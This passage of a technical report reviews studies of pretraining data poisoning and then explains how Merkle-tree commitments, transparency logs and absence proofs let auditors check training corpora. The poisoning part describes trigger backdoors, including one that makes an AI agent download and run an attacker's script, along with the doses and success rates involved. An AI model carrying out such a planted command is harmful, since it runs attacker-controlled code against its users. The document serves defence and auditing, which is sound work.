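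Clean data can even strengthen an attack, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on 600 poisoned examples of a narrow task, all containing a trigger. On general questions that contained the trigger, the model showed the planted behaviour in 8.1% of its answers. When they added 20,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the figure rose to 71.9%.

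They explain this with a simple regression model. In outline, the tendency to show the behaviour is *as* + *bt*, where *s* is 1 if the input belongs to the training task and *t* is 1 if it contains the trigger, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are always 1 in the poisoned examples, so the data show only that *a* + *b* is large, and training gives most of the weight to *a*. A general question with the trigger has *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, so the tendency is just *b*, which is small. Clean examples have *s* = 1 and *t* = 0 and don't show the behaviour, which forces *a* towards zero and shifts the weight to *b*, so the trigger then works on any question.

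Clarke and colleagues still found a minimum number of poisoned examples below which no amount of clean data helped the backdoor form. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and a web corpus is much more varied. The experiments also all involved fine-tuning or a small image classifier, so it is unclear how much carries over to pretraining. But testing suspicious documents on their own could miss a backdoor that appears once they are mixed with clean text.

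The percentage of corrupted data does matter when an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured how much higher the model's perplexity on clean text was than a clean model's. The increase approximately followed a power law, *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and the exponent *a* changed with model size and training time. The damage therefore shrinks as the corrupted share shrinks, so adding clean text protects the model. Clean text protects less against a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger.

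### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Making a model produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. A more serious objection is that Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document backdoor at the end of pretraining, before the stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Their own tests partly supported the view that later training removes backdoors. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training that opposes the planted behaviour. The success rate of the language switch fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a real developer would not.

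Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour with a fuller training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single planted command could do many kinds of harm.

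The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that a user at a targeted organisation might type without knowing it was a trigger. The researchers gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the planted command at least once.

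| Parameters | Everyday trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the everyday trigger, the results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a user faces a lower risk on any single request. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 50.9% of tries with the everyday trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk, 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries (1 − 0.982<sup>32</sup>). The actual figure was 10.5%, so a minority of prompts accounted for most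 of the successes.

The later training did not remove the backdoor. Given the everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the planted command in 30.2% of tries after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the format in which an agent issues commands, so it could then act on the planted association. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and without a trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

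But a dose of 0.1% meant about 500,000 planted documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. At Graf and colleagues' rates, getting that many into a corpus would take about 13 million comments, compared with 6,500 for 250. The wording mattered too. Hu and colleagues wrote the documents in two ways, and the less effective one got the 4-billion-parameter model to only 3.2% with the everyday trigger.

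They also tried smaller doses on the 4-billion model, using the rare trigger and one training run per dose.

| Planted documents | Share of tokens | At least once in 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest dose did slightly better than one 20 times larger, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. With 250 documents, the agent never produced the command after the later training in any of the five runs across the three model sizes. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned a simpler behaviour at an earlier stage and used much longer documents. The new ones were about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them are closer in total tokens to the original 250, and at that dose the success rate ranged from zero to 1.4%. There is no evidence yet that a few hundred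 documents can plant a harmful action that survives in a finished agent.

### Planted preferences fade

Graf and colleagues tested a subtler influence, in which a model learns to prefer one brand to its competitor. The bias needs no trigger, so it could affect any user who asks about the two brands. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted text favouring one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model did so about half the time.

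At a dose of 0.1%, pretraining shifted this figure by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points, depending on model size. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, or about 40%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0 points, or 14%, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than one point.

The results from before fine-tuning fit the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. When both shares were ten times higher, the shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points. The shifts were close in each comparison, even though the larger model had a tenth of the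 planted share, and it had about twice as much planted text.

The fading is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted preferences survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, also at 0.1%. Their study used different fine-tuning data and many more pairs of products and facts, and either difference could matter.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size, while Graf and colleagues' preferences faded more in larger models. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

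- A trigger limits the planted behaviour to situations that clean fine-tuning data rarely contains. A general preference has no such protection, because any fine-tuning that changes how a model discusses products could weaken it.
- Hu and colleagues trained their agents to run commands, which gave the planted command a way to appear. The chat training in the other study had no similar connection to the brands.
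- One study counted rare successes over 32 tries, while the other measured an average shift in probabilities. A small remaining effect looks larger by the first measure.
- The model sizes overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Together, the two studies show that developers can't count on clean post-training to remove what was planted in pretraining, and that an effect seen right after pretraining may mostly disappear before anyone uses the model. Larger models could be more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others.

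### What remains untested

The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times that size. The largest agent in Hu and colleagues' experiments had 4 billion parameters. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks succeeded more often as size increased throughout the range they tested, but they could not afford to test larger ones.

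None of these experiments included a middle training stage on selected text like Olmo 3's. Such a stage could weaken a backdoor, as further training on clean data did for Pythia, or give planted documents more influence if they were selected.

The planted behaviours were also simple. For gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command, the model only has to connect a trigger with one kind of output. A coding assistant that adds a different subtle security flaw to each program would have to adapt the flaw to the code. It is unknown whether a few hundred documents, or even 0.1% of a corpus, could teach that. The effect of triggers that depend on a combination of circumstances rather than a particular string is also unknown.

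Developers of large models could answer some of these questions by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own training runs and testing which ones still work at the end, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

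## Hashing a corpus and building a Merkle tree

If a few hundred documents among billions can change a model, an auditor needs to know that nobody has removed or altered even one document since the developer recorded the corpus. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check this against a single 32-byte value, the root. To compute it, the developer chooses what to hash, fixes how to write it as bytes, hashes each document, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left.

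### Choosing what to hash

The developer can hash the raw crawl files, the text extracted from them, or the token sequences that the training program reads.

Raw crawl files hold each web server's response as the crawler received it, including the page's code. Common Crawl's files are public, so an auditor can compare the developer's copy with one the developer doesn't control. The auditor can also rerun the extraction and filtering to check whether they produce the declared corpus. But a commitment to the raw files alone doesn't show which pages the model was trained on, because filters remove most of them. Raw files can also be incomplete, since Common Crawl cuts pages off at 5 MiB, and did so at 1 MiB before March 2025 (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

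People can read and search extracted text, so it is the natural choice for a content audit. It is also much smaller than the raw files. The raw files of the August 2026 crawl take up 84.78 TiB when compressed, and the plain-text versions take up 5.84 TiB (one TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

Token sequences are the exact input to training. Training programs usually use fixed-length sequences, so they join short documents and split long ones, which makes the sequences harder to trace back to individual web pages. An auditor who wants to rerun a training step needs these sequences, because a small difference in how the developer cut up the text would change the result.

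A developer can build separate trees for the raw pages, the extracted text and the token sequences. An auditor can then sample raw pages, run the declared extraction program on them and compare the output with the committed text. The auditor can also tokenize that text and compare the result with the committed tokens. If the developer commits to only one form, token sequences are the most useful for checking what the model trained on, and extracted text is the most useful for checking what the corpus contains.

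### Fixing the bytes

A hash depends on every byte, so the same text can produce different hashes if it is stored as different bytes. Computers can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and mark the end of a line in more than one way. File formats also change. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announced a correction to one header line in one type of record. Anyone who regenerated older files with the corrected header would get different hashes even though no page had changed.

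The developer needs a canonical format, a set of rules that gives each document exactly one byte form. The rules should cover character encoding, line endings and the order of fields. Cleaning up the text only for hashing is risky. If the rules removed invisible characters but the training data kept them, an attacker could build a trigger from those characters, and the committed text would not contain it. The developer should clean the corpus first, then hash and train on the same version.

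Each document also needs an identifier and metadata, such as its web address and retrieval time. If the hash covered only the text, someone could later swap the addresses of two pages without changing the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes a record for labelled traffic recordings that combines each recording's identifier, label and file hashes. The hash of this record becomes a leaf, the lowest level of the tree. A similar record for a web page could contain its identifier, address, retrieval time and the hash of its text.

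The format must also show where each field ends. Otherwise identifier 12 with the text "3 apples" would produce the same bytes as identifier 123 with the text " apples". Writing each field's length in front of it prevents this.

### Leaves, nodes and the root

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the usual reference for the construction. This internet specification, which replaced RFC 6962, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but the same tree works for any list of data.

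Let *r*<sub>*i*</sub> be the record of document *i*, *H* a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ the operation of joining two strings of bytes. The leaf for document *i* is

*L*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(0x00 ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

and the inner node above two hashes *A* and *B* is

*N* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *A* ‖ *B*).

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The developer pairs neighbouring leaves to get the first level of inner nodes, pairs those to get the next, and continues up to the root.

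### An example with eight pages

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that returns a whole number from 0 to 96:

*h*(*p*, *a*, *b*) = (50*p* + 3*a* + 7*b*) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. For a leaf, *p* is 0, *a* is the page's position and *b* is its text. For an inner node, *p* is 1, and *a* and *b* are the hashes on the left and right below it. The corpus consists of eight recipe pages, numbered 0 to 7, and the entire text of each is a baking time in minutes.

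| Level | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Text of pages 0 to 7 | 13, 7, 30, 45, 21, 8, 17, 50 |
| Leaves | 91, 52, 22, 33, 62, 71, 40, 80 |
| Nodes above two pages | 8, 56, 54, 51 |
| Nodes above four pages | 78, 84 |
| Root | 96 |

Suppose an auditor knows the root and wants to check that page 5, with the text 8, is in the corpus. The developer sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: 62, 51 and 78. The auditor then calculates:

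1. The leaf for page 5 is *h*(0, 5, 8) = 71.
2. Its left neighbour is 62, so the node above them is *h*(1, 62, 71) = 54.
3. The right neighbour of that node is 51, which gives *h*(1, 54, 51) = 84.
4. The left neighbour of that node is 78, which gives *h*(1, 78, 84) = 96.

The result matches the root. The auditor didn't need any of the other seven pages.

If someone changes the baking time on page 5 from 8 to 10 minutes, the leaf becomes 85, the nodes above it become 55 and 87, and the root becomes 20. An auditor with both trees can find the altered page by working down from the top. The left half has the hash 78 in both trees, so the change is on the right. The node above pages 6 and 7 is 51 in both trees, which leaves pages 4 and 5, and only the leaf for page 5 differs.

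The toy function is far too weak for real use. A baking time of 105 minutes on page 5 would give the same root as 8 minutes, because 105 is 8 + 97. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs instead of 97.

### Why leaves and nodes need different prefixes

Without the prefix bytes, a leaf could pass for an inner node. An inner node would be the hash of 64 bytes, made up of two 32-byte hashes. Suppose leaves were plain hashes of text, and a dishonest developer put this 64-byte document in the corpus:

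*P* = *x* ‖ *H*(*Q*),

where *Q* is some other document and *x* is any 32 bytes. The leaf for *P* would be *H*(*x* ‖ *H*(*Q*)), which is also the node above *x* and *H*(*Q*). The developer could show *P* to one auditor and give another a valid-looking proof that the corpus contains *Q*.

Requiring documents to be readable text offers little protection. Even if the rule allowed only the 128 ASCII characters, each byte of *H*(*Q*) would qualify with probability 1/2, and all 32 bytes with probability 2<sup>−32</sup>. The developer would have to try about 4.3 billion small variations of *Q*, which would take a single processor core a few hours at most.

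The trees that commit to Bitcoin's transactions have this weakness, but the attack is harder there because a transaction must follow a strict format. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that forging a proof would take about 2<sup>81</sup> attempts and cites another estimate of 2<sup>60</sup>. Finding two transactions with the same hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

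With the prefixes, the hash input for *P*'s leaf starts with the byte 0x00 and the input for the node starts with 0x01, so their hashes differ. Certificate log software listed on pkg.go.dev (2025), a catalogue of Go programs, uses the same two bytes. Publishing the number of documents also helps, because it lets a verifier detect that the false proof for *Q* contains one hash too many. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists a similar check among the possible remedies for Bitcoin.

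### What goes wrong with duplicated leaves

When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, one has no partner, and Bitcoin pairs it with itself. The lists *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* therefore have the same root, as Voight (2012) pointed out in *Full Disclosure*. Attackers could have used this to make Bitcoin software reject valid blocks of transactions, although Bitcoin Optech knows of no such attack.

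In a corpus, the flaw would let a developer hide repeated documents. A tree over exactly ten billion documents has 9,765,625 hashes left after ten rounds of pairing. Because that number is odd and the last hash covers 1,024 documents, the developer could add a second copy of those documents without changing the root. The developer could also choose which documents come last.

Laurie and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the unpaired hash up a level unchanged. Formally, for a list *D* of *n* > 1 records, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. Then

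root(*D*) = *H*(0x01 ‖ root(first *k* records) ‖ root(remaining *n* − *k* records)),

and the root of a single record is its leaf. For seven records, *k* is 4, so the left side covers four records and the right side three. The number of records fully determines the shape of the tree.

These mistakes still appear in new designs. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Merkle tree over a language model's training documents so that data sellers can show what a buyer used. Its formulas have no prefixes, and they duplicate the last hash when a level has an odd number of hashes. In its training log, the root covers only the documents' identifiers, so someone could rewrite a document under its old identifier without changing the root, unless the identifiers were hashes of the text.

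### Scaling up to ten billion documents

Each additional level doubles the number of documents that a tree can hold. Thirty-three levels above the leaves can hold 2<sup>33</sup>, or about 8.6 billion, and 34 can hold about 17.2 billion, so a tree over ten billion documents needs 34. An inclusion proof for that tree needs at most 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,088 bytes, and doubling the corpus would add only 32 bytes. The developer stores the whole tree, which contains about 20 billion hashes and takes up 640 GB.

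Hashing a corpus of this size is cheap compared with training on it. eBACS (2026), a project that measures the speed of cryptographic software, includes a 2022 Intel laptop processor running at 1,600 MHz among its test machines. On this processor, eBACS measured SHA-256 at 2.05 clock cycles per byte for long inputs. One core can therefore hash about

1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> / 2.05 ≈ 780 million bytes per second.

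The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages and 360 TiB of uncompressed data. At this speed, one core would need almost six days to hash it. The table gives estimates for other forms of data and for 64 such cores in parallel. The last row assumes four bytes per token.

| Data | Size | One core | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 crawl, uncompressed | 360 TiB | 5.9 days | 2.2 hours |
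| The same raw files, compressed | 84.78 TiB | 33 hours | 31 minutes |
| Its extracted text, compressed | 5.84 TiB | 2.3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix, as tokens | 23.7 TB | 8.4 hours | 8 minutes |

Combining the leaves adds little time, since one core would compute all the inner nodes for 2.14 billion pages in about six minutes. Reading the data could take longer than hashing it, because 64 cores would hash 50 GB per second and many storage systems can't deliver data that fast. Hashing the compressed files saves time, but it makes the root depend on the compression program and its settings.

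### Committing to order and repetition

A list of the documents in a corpus doesn't show how the developer used them in training. Two developers could commit to the same ten billion documents and train quite different models if one used every page once and the other repeated some pages and skipped others. If 36 planted pages each appeared seven times, the most that Olmo 3's mix allowed, a model would be trained on 252 copies in total, though repeated copies may have less effect than distinct documents.

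Some trees sort their leaves before pairing them, so anyone with the same set of documents gets the same root, whatever order the documents were in. In the tree that Laurie and colleagues define, swapping two different documents changes the root. But that root may only reflect the order in which the developer stored the files, since training programs usually shuffle their data. The developer has to commit separately to the training order, which can affect the model even if every document is harmless.

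One solution is to commit to the recipe for the order: each source's share of the mix (its mixture weight), the number of passes over the data, the shuffling program and its random seed. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset and, separately, the data order, random seeds and other settings. Anyone with the dataset can then work out which examples belong to each training step. The published recipe is short, but a new version of the shuffling program could produce a different order from the same seed.

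The alternative is to list the contents of every batch. Xu and colleagues record the document identifiers used at each step, or at chosen checkpoints, and link the entries in a chain:

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> ‖ entry<sub>*t*</sub>).

Changing one entry changes every later value in the chain. This list doesn't depend on a shuffling program, but it is much longer than a recipe. It also grows during training, so the developer can still choose later batches after seeing how the model responds to earlier ones. Building a tree over the full list before training would prevent this, though an auditor would still have to check that the developer followed the list.

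### Hash checks for datasets that people download again

Image hashes stop the split-view attack, in which an attacker replaces the images at a dataset's URLs, but only if maintainers publish the hashes and downloaders check them.

Few people used this defence when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Of the ten datasets in their original study, only two older collections of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with such hashes. Neither had an official download program. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular unofficial programs could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig required users to run a separate script.

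Some maintainers had published other kinds of hashes that didn't protect the images. A version of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, had hashes of each image's URL and caption, which don't change when an attacker replaces the image.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no such hashes.

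The maintainer also has to compute the hashes before an attacker takes over a domain. Hashes computed from a later download will match the attacker's images, so verification will accept them.

Strict checking can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 images of Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded them again in 2023.

| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number |
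|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |

A downloader who insisted on exact matches would reject 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Most of the changes to these images were probably harmless. Websites often resize images, crop them or save them in another format, and the researchers had found no sign of the attack in this dataset.

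### Why perceptual hashes don't solve this

A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so a check against it would accept many of the resized and re-encoded copies. COYO-700M, a dataset of about 700 million captioned images, includes hashes of this kind. They help detect accidental changes but don't stop an attacker.

A perceptual hash has to give many different images the same value to tolerate small changes. An attacker can adjust a poisoned image's pixels until its hash matches the original's. This search is infeasible with SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more images than SHA-256 but wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack, and that preventing it without losing those images needs new ideas.

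Tolerant hashes for text would have a similar problem, because adding a short planted comment to a long article might change the hash very little.

Developers can avoid the trade-off by hashing a stored copy of the data. Language model developers normally store their text anyway. They can then use exact hashes without losing any documents, because the stored bytes don't change when the original website does.

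### What the root proves

A matching root proves that the auditor has the same records and texts, byte for byte and in the same order, that the developer computed the root from. An inclusion proof gives the same assurance about a single document. Neither proves that the metadata is true, because the developer could have entered a false web address before hashing.

The same holds for a poisoned document that was already in the corpus when it was hashed. Its leaf is as valid as any other, and the developer can produce a correct inclusion proof for it. Dahme, for example, trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound after relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a dataset of about 9,600. The model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the false labels. In Dahme's proposed defence, the training program recomputes the Merkle root before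 it loads any data and stops if the root doesn't match. This would catch someone who changed the labels after the commitment. If the person who labelled the recordings had made the same 48 changes beforehand, the root would match and training would go ahead.

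## Publishing a commitment and answering questions about it

A Merkle root helps an auditor only if the developer can't replace it later. Suppose a developer keeps the root private and someone then finds 250 planted documents in the corpus. The developer could delete them, compute a new root and present it as the original. To prevent this, the developer has to publish the root early, in a place where nobody can change it unnoticed. People may then ask whether particular documents are in the corpus, and the developer may want to answer without revealing the rest.

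### When to publish the root

The best time to publish a commitment is just before training starts, when the developer doesn't yet know which documents will cause trouble. The published statement should name the training run and give the number of documents and the format rules. Without a named run, a developer could publish roots for five different corpora and later pick whichever looks best.

An outside party can timestamp the root by signing it together with the current time. A date written by the developer proves little, because the developer can write any date. The outside party receives only the 32-byte root, so the corpus stays private. The timestamp proves that the root existed by that time, though the developer may have computed it earlier.

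Dahme lists three places to publish a root: the version history of a code repository, a transparency log, or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain. A version history is the weakest choice if the developer controls the repository, because the developer can then rewrite it. Su and colleagues use a blockchain and put only the roots of the dataset and starting model on it, because the files are too large.

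A timestamp doesn't stop a developer from showing different roots to different people. A developer could remove a collection of pirated books from one copy of the corpus, compute a root for each copy, and get both roots timestamped on the same day. The developer could then give a publisher's lawyer the root of the copy without the books, and a safety auditor the root of the copy with them. Every proof would verify against the root its recipient held, so the lawyer and the auditor wouldn't notice the deception unless they compared roots.

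### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't rewrite without detection. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specify for website certificates. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites' identities, and a mistake or break-in at one can lead it to issue a certificate to an impostor. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces Certificate Transparency to a 2011 attack on one such company, DigiNotar. The logs let a website's owner discover bad certificates but don't prevent them.

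The same design works for corpus roots:

1. The developer signs a statement containing the root and the name of the training run, and submits it to the log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the statement.
3. The operator adds the statement as a new leaf at the end of the log's own Merkle tree. This tree is separate from the corpus tree, whose root is inside the statement.
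4. The operator regularly signs and publishes a checkpoint, which gives the log's current size and root.
5. Anyone who receives the statement asks for an inclusion proof against a checkpoint.
6. Monitors download all new entries, so they can notice two roots for one training run, or a statement that someone else submitted in the developer's name.

If the operator breaks the promise in step 2, the signed timestamp is evidence against the operator.

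A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint contains everything in an older one, in the same order. The toy tree from the previous section can serve as a log if its eight leaves stand for log entries. When the log had six entries, its root combined the node above the first four, 78, with the node above the next two, 54:

*h*(1, 78, 54) = 80.

The log now has eight entries, and its root is 96. The operator sends three hashes: 78, 54 and 51, where 51 is the node above the two new entries. A reader who saved the old root, 80, checks that 78 and 54 combine to give it. The reader then combines 54 and 51 to get 84, and 78 and 84 to get 96. Both roots match, so the first six entries are unchanged.

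If the operator had altered the last of those six entries, as in the earlier example of page 5, the node above it would be 55 and the new root would be 20. The old root requires 54 in that position and the new root requires 55, so the correctly computed node values can't satisfy both checks. With SHA-256, finding other values that satisfy both is infeasible. A consistency proof for a log of a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes, or just under 1 kB.

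### Witnesses

The operator can still cheat by keeping two different logs and showing them to different readers, each of whom would see a list that only ever grows. Laurie and colleagues warn about this and conclude that users have to treat a log as a trusted third party. Their specification leaves the remedy to other work.

One remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the checkpoints. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. Users then accept a checkpoint only if at least *N* of *M* witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 2*N* signatures between them, so at least

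2*N* − *M*

witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, at least five would have to be dishonest or compromised. IETF (2024), in slides on this approach, notes that a witness can also supply a timestamp, which would make the date less dependent on the log's operator.

The witness network described in a transparency.dev article has 15 devices held by different custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, runs it. According to the article, more independent groups would make the network stronger. Witnesses also don't check the contents of entries, so a false statement about a corpus gets the same signatures as a true one.

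### Existing logs for models and datasets

Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar system for datasets of web images. It would publish each image's address, caption and hash, so that a compromised maintainer couldn't give different lists to different people. Others could also use it to find wrong captions and expired addresses.

Existing work mostly covers finished models. Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, runs a public log called Rekor. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore's method to models. The publisher logs in with an existing Google, Microsoft or similar account and receives a certificate, typically valid for about 10 minutes. The publisher then signs the model's hash, and Rekor stores the signature and returns an inclusion proof. For the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, hashing 2.3 TB of files took 32 minutes and the remaining steps took less than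 a second.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the software, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned the signature format into a standard. NVIDIA signs all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). The standard also allows signatures with ordinary keys or certificates, so a signed model isn't necessarily in a public log. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used the site's earlier signing feature.

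A signature on a model shows who published it but not what data went into it. The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the OpenSSF method to datasets. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that combines logs with special hardware to record each stage of a model's development. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has a more general framework, SCITT, for signed statements about software. In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues described SCITT as early-stage and unsuitable for production.

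A developer could put the signed hash of a corpus record in Rekor today. But none of these projects is a public log where people can look up the corpora behind language models, and developers have little reason to start one. Browsers can create pressure to use Certificate Transparency logs by refusing certificates that aren't in one, but nobody does the same for training data.

### Keeping the documents secret

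The root by itself reveals almost nothing about the documents, but an inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring leaf. In the toy tree, the proof for page 5 included 62, the leaf of page 4. Anyone can try baking times until *h*(0, 4, *b*) equals 62 and learn that the baking time on page 4 is 21 minutes. SHA-256 doesn't prevent such guessing if a document has few plausible versions, as with a known form that contains a person's name and one of 1,000 diagnoses.

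Like the forecaster in the first section, the developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value *s*<sub>*i*</sub> to each record before hashing it:

*L*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(0x00 ‖ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>).

If each random value is 32 bytes long, the values for ten billion documents take up 320 GB. To prove that a document is in the corpus, the developer reveals the document's random value along with the usual inclusion proof.

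Secret values make it harder for outsiders to check whether their own text is in the corpus. With plain hashes and a public list of leaves, a blogger who knew the record format could hash a post and look it up without asking anyone. With secret values, the blogger has to send the post to the developer and wait for an answer. The developer can prove that the post is in the corpus, but showing that it isn't requires a different kind of proof.

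### Proving that a document is absent

To prove that a document is not in the corpus, the developer can use a second tree whose leaves are sorted. The developer shows two adjacent leaves, one below the document's value and one above it. If the document were in the corpus, its leaf would be between them.

Sorting the eight recipes by baking time gives 7, 8, 13, 17, 21, 30, 45 and 50. With the same toy function, their tree has the root 91. To prove that no recipe takes 25 minutes, the developer shows that 21 is in position 4 and 30 in position 5, counting from zero, and sends the hashes 57 and 63. The auditor then calculates:

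1. The two leaves are *h*(0, 4, 21) = 62 and *h*(0, 5, 30) = 31.
2. The node above them is *h*(1, 62, 31) = 65.
3. Its right neighbour is 57, which gives *h*(1, 65, 57) = 62.
4. The left neighbour of that node is 63, which gives *h*(1, 63, 62) = 91.

A real tree would sort documents by their hashes. For ten billion documents, the two inclusion proofs would total at most about 2.2 kB.

The proof assumes that the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could put a 25-minute recipe at the end, after the 50-minute one, and the neighbours 21 and 30 would still seem to prove its absence. Someone with access to the full corpus has to check the order once and confirm that the sorted tree contains the same documents as the main one.

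Proving that a document is absent can also conflict with keeping the dataset secret. If each document's place depends on a secret random value, an outsider can't tell which two neighbours should surround a missing document. If it depends on a plain hash, every absence proof reveals two hashes that people can use to test guesses about the dataset's contents. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge set, a commitment that supports proofs of presence and absence while revealing almost nothing else about the contents.

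They use a verifiable random function, which only the holder of a secret key *k* can compute but whose results anyone can check. For a document *x*, the value is

*y* = *H*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *H*<sub>1</sub> turns the document into an element of a mathematical group in which finding *k* from such powers is infeasible. The developer publishes *g*<sup>*k*</sup>, with *g* a fixed element, and can prove that both powers use the same *k* without revealing it. If the developer sorts the tree by *y*, each document has exactly one correct place, and the neighbours' values look random to everyone else. The outsider still depends on the developer to answer each question.

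### When one character changes

An absence proof covers only one exact string of bytes. If the blogger's post is in the corpus with a corrected typo or an extra space, its hash is different and the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. A dishonest developer could add a space to every document before committing to the corpus, and then prove the absence of every page on the web. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this reliance on exact matches a key drawback of cryptographic methods and suggest that it may limit them mainly to data with only one possible form, such as metadata and training timestamps.

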